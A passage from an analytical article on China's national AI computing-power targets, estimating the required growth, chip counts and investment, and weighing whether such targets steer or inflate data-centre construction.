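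(9,800 ÷ 1,590)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 44%

This assumes that the target is in FP16, like MIIT's quarterly totals, and refers to the end of 2030. Capacity has so far grown faster than the target requires, reaching 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September 2026. Meeting the target from there would take growth of only about 37% a year.

IDC forecasts 10,524 EFLOPS for 2030, 7% above MIIT's target of 9,800, and its past forecasts for China have been too low. Reaching the target would therefore be weak evidence that it had led to much additional construction.

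Adding 8,210 EFLOPS would still take about 8.3 million H100s or 10.5 million Ascend 910Cs, which is 2.1 million 910Cs a year. If data centres also replaced all the chips they had at the end of 2025, they would need about 2.5 million a year. That is slightly below the 2.6 million AI chips a year that Huxiu estimates SMIC could make, although not all of those would be as fast as a 910C. Faster chips or more imports would make the target easier to reach.

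The same MIIT plan calls for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, or an average of 760 billion yuan a year. China Daily converts the total to $566 billion. Information infrastructure includes communications networks as well as AI computing.

At the $31 million per EFLOPS implied by Guizhou's spending in the earlier comparison, AI equipment for another 8,210 EFLOPS would cost about 1.8 trillion yuan, almost half of the 3.8 trillion total. At the $83 million implied by IDC's forecast for 2025, it would cost 4.9 trillion, more than the whole budget. Prices per EFLOPS will probably fall as chips improve, but the 3.8 trillion shouldn't be quoted as the cost of reaching 9,800 EFLOPS.

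### Do the targets steer investment or inflate it?

One argument for targets is that they coordinate many decisions at once. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in the DigiChina collection that China's hierarchical system can align laws, permits and local trials quickly once the government decides that an industry is strategic. Her example is robotaxis, which had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities, while companies could operate them commercially in six American cities, even though several American companies had started years earlier.

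Targets also influence lending. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes five-year plans as high-level guidance rather than real planning, but notes that this one has money behind it. Some large banks were aiming to increase loans to innovative companies by about 30%, and loans to small and medium-sized technology companies had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. Companies and local officials can therefore expect credit and permits to follow the targets.

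It is much harder to show that the targets caused the growth in the three figures. The State Council wrote its 2017 plan five years before ChatGPT, and demand for AI has since risen in countries without such targets. Some of China's growth would surely have happened without a plan, though probably with different companies and in different places.

Beating a target can also mean the target was low. Jeremy Wallace, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, writes that Chinese clean-energy plans have tended to "under promise, over deliver". China added about 950 gigawatts of solar power in five years, with annual additions rising from 55 gigawatts to 315. Wallace is writing about energy, but the 2017 AI targets may follow the same pattern. They required growth of only about 20% a year after 2020, less than CAICT reported for either 2024 or 2025.

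Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says that local governments "raced to build data centers" to meet regional and national targets, often without considering power supplies or actual demand. This would help explain the underused local centres. Schaefer also says that many small, scattered sites compete with the large cloud companies for a limited supply of AI chips, and use them less efficiently.

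Local governments still report progress by size. The Beijing Municipal Government put its goal of a 550 billion yuan AI industry in the headline of its report on 2025. It also reported that the city added 38 EFLOPS of AI computing power that year, bringing its total computing capacity to 60 EFLOPS. The conflicting regional totals suggest that a city can get closer to a revenue target by using a broader definition of the industry.

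The central government has acknowledged parts of this problem. The "AI + manufacturing" plan warns against "rat race" competition, in which many companies crowd into the same business and weaken one another. The five-year plan calls for monitoring production capacity and acting against "vicious competition" across industry. For computing, it calls for "orderly development", with only "moderate" expansion in regions with suitable conditions, and for feasibility studies before anyone builds the largest clusters. Schaefer reads the wording on computing as a sign that central planners are taking back control over where capacity gets built.

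These warnings don't show how common duplication is, and some overlap is useful when no one knows which technology will succeed. But officials would have little reason to repeat them if local investment were going where it was needed. Chinese targets seem to work well for getting things built and much less reliably for getting them used. CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, told China Daily that policy attention had shifted from building computing facilities to whether companies can find and use them.

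Targets for use can go wrong in similar ways. A manufacturer might buy an AI system to qualify for a subsidy and hardly use it, yet still count as an adopter. The "AI + manufacturing" plan encourages local governments to hand out vouchers for computing and models, which could have the same effect. Officials also select the 1,000 benchmark companies themselves, so they can meet that target just by completing the list.
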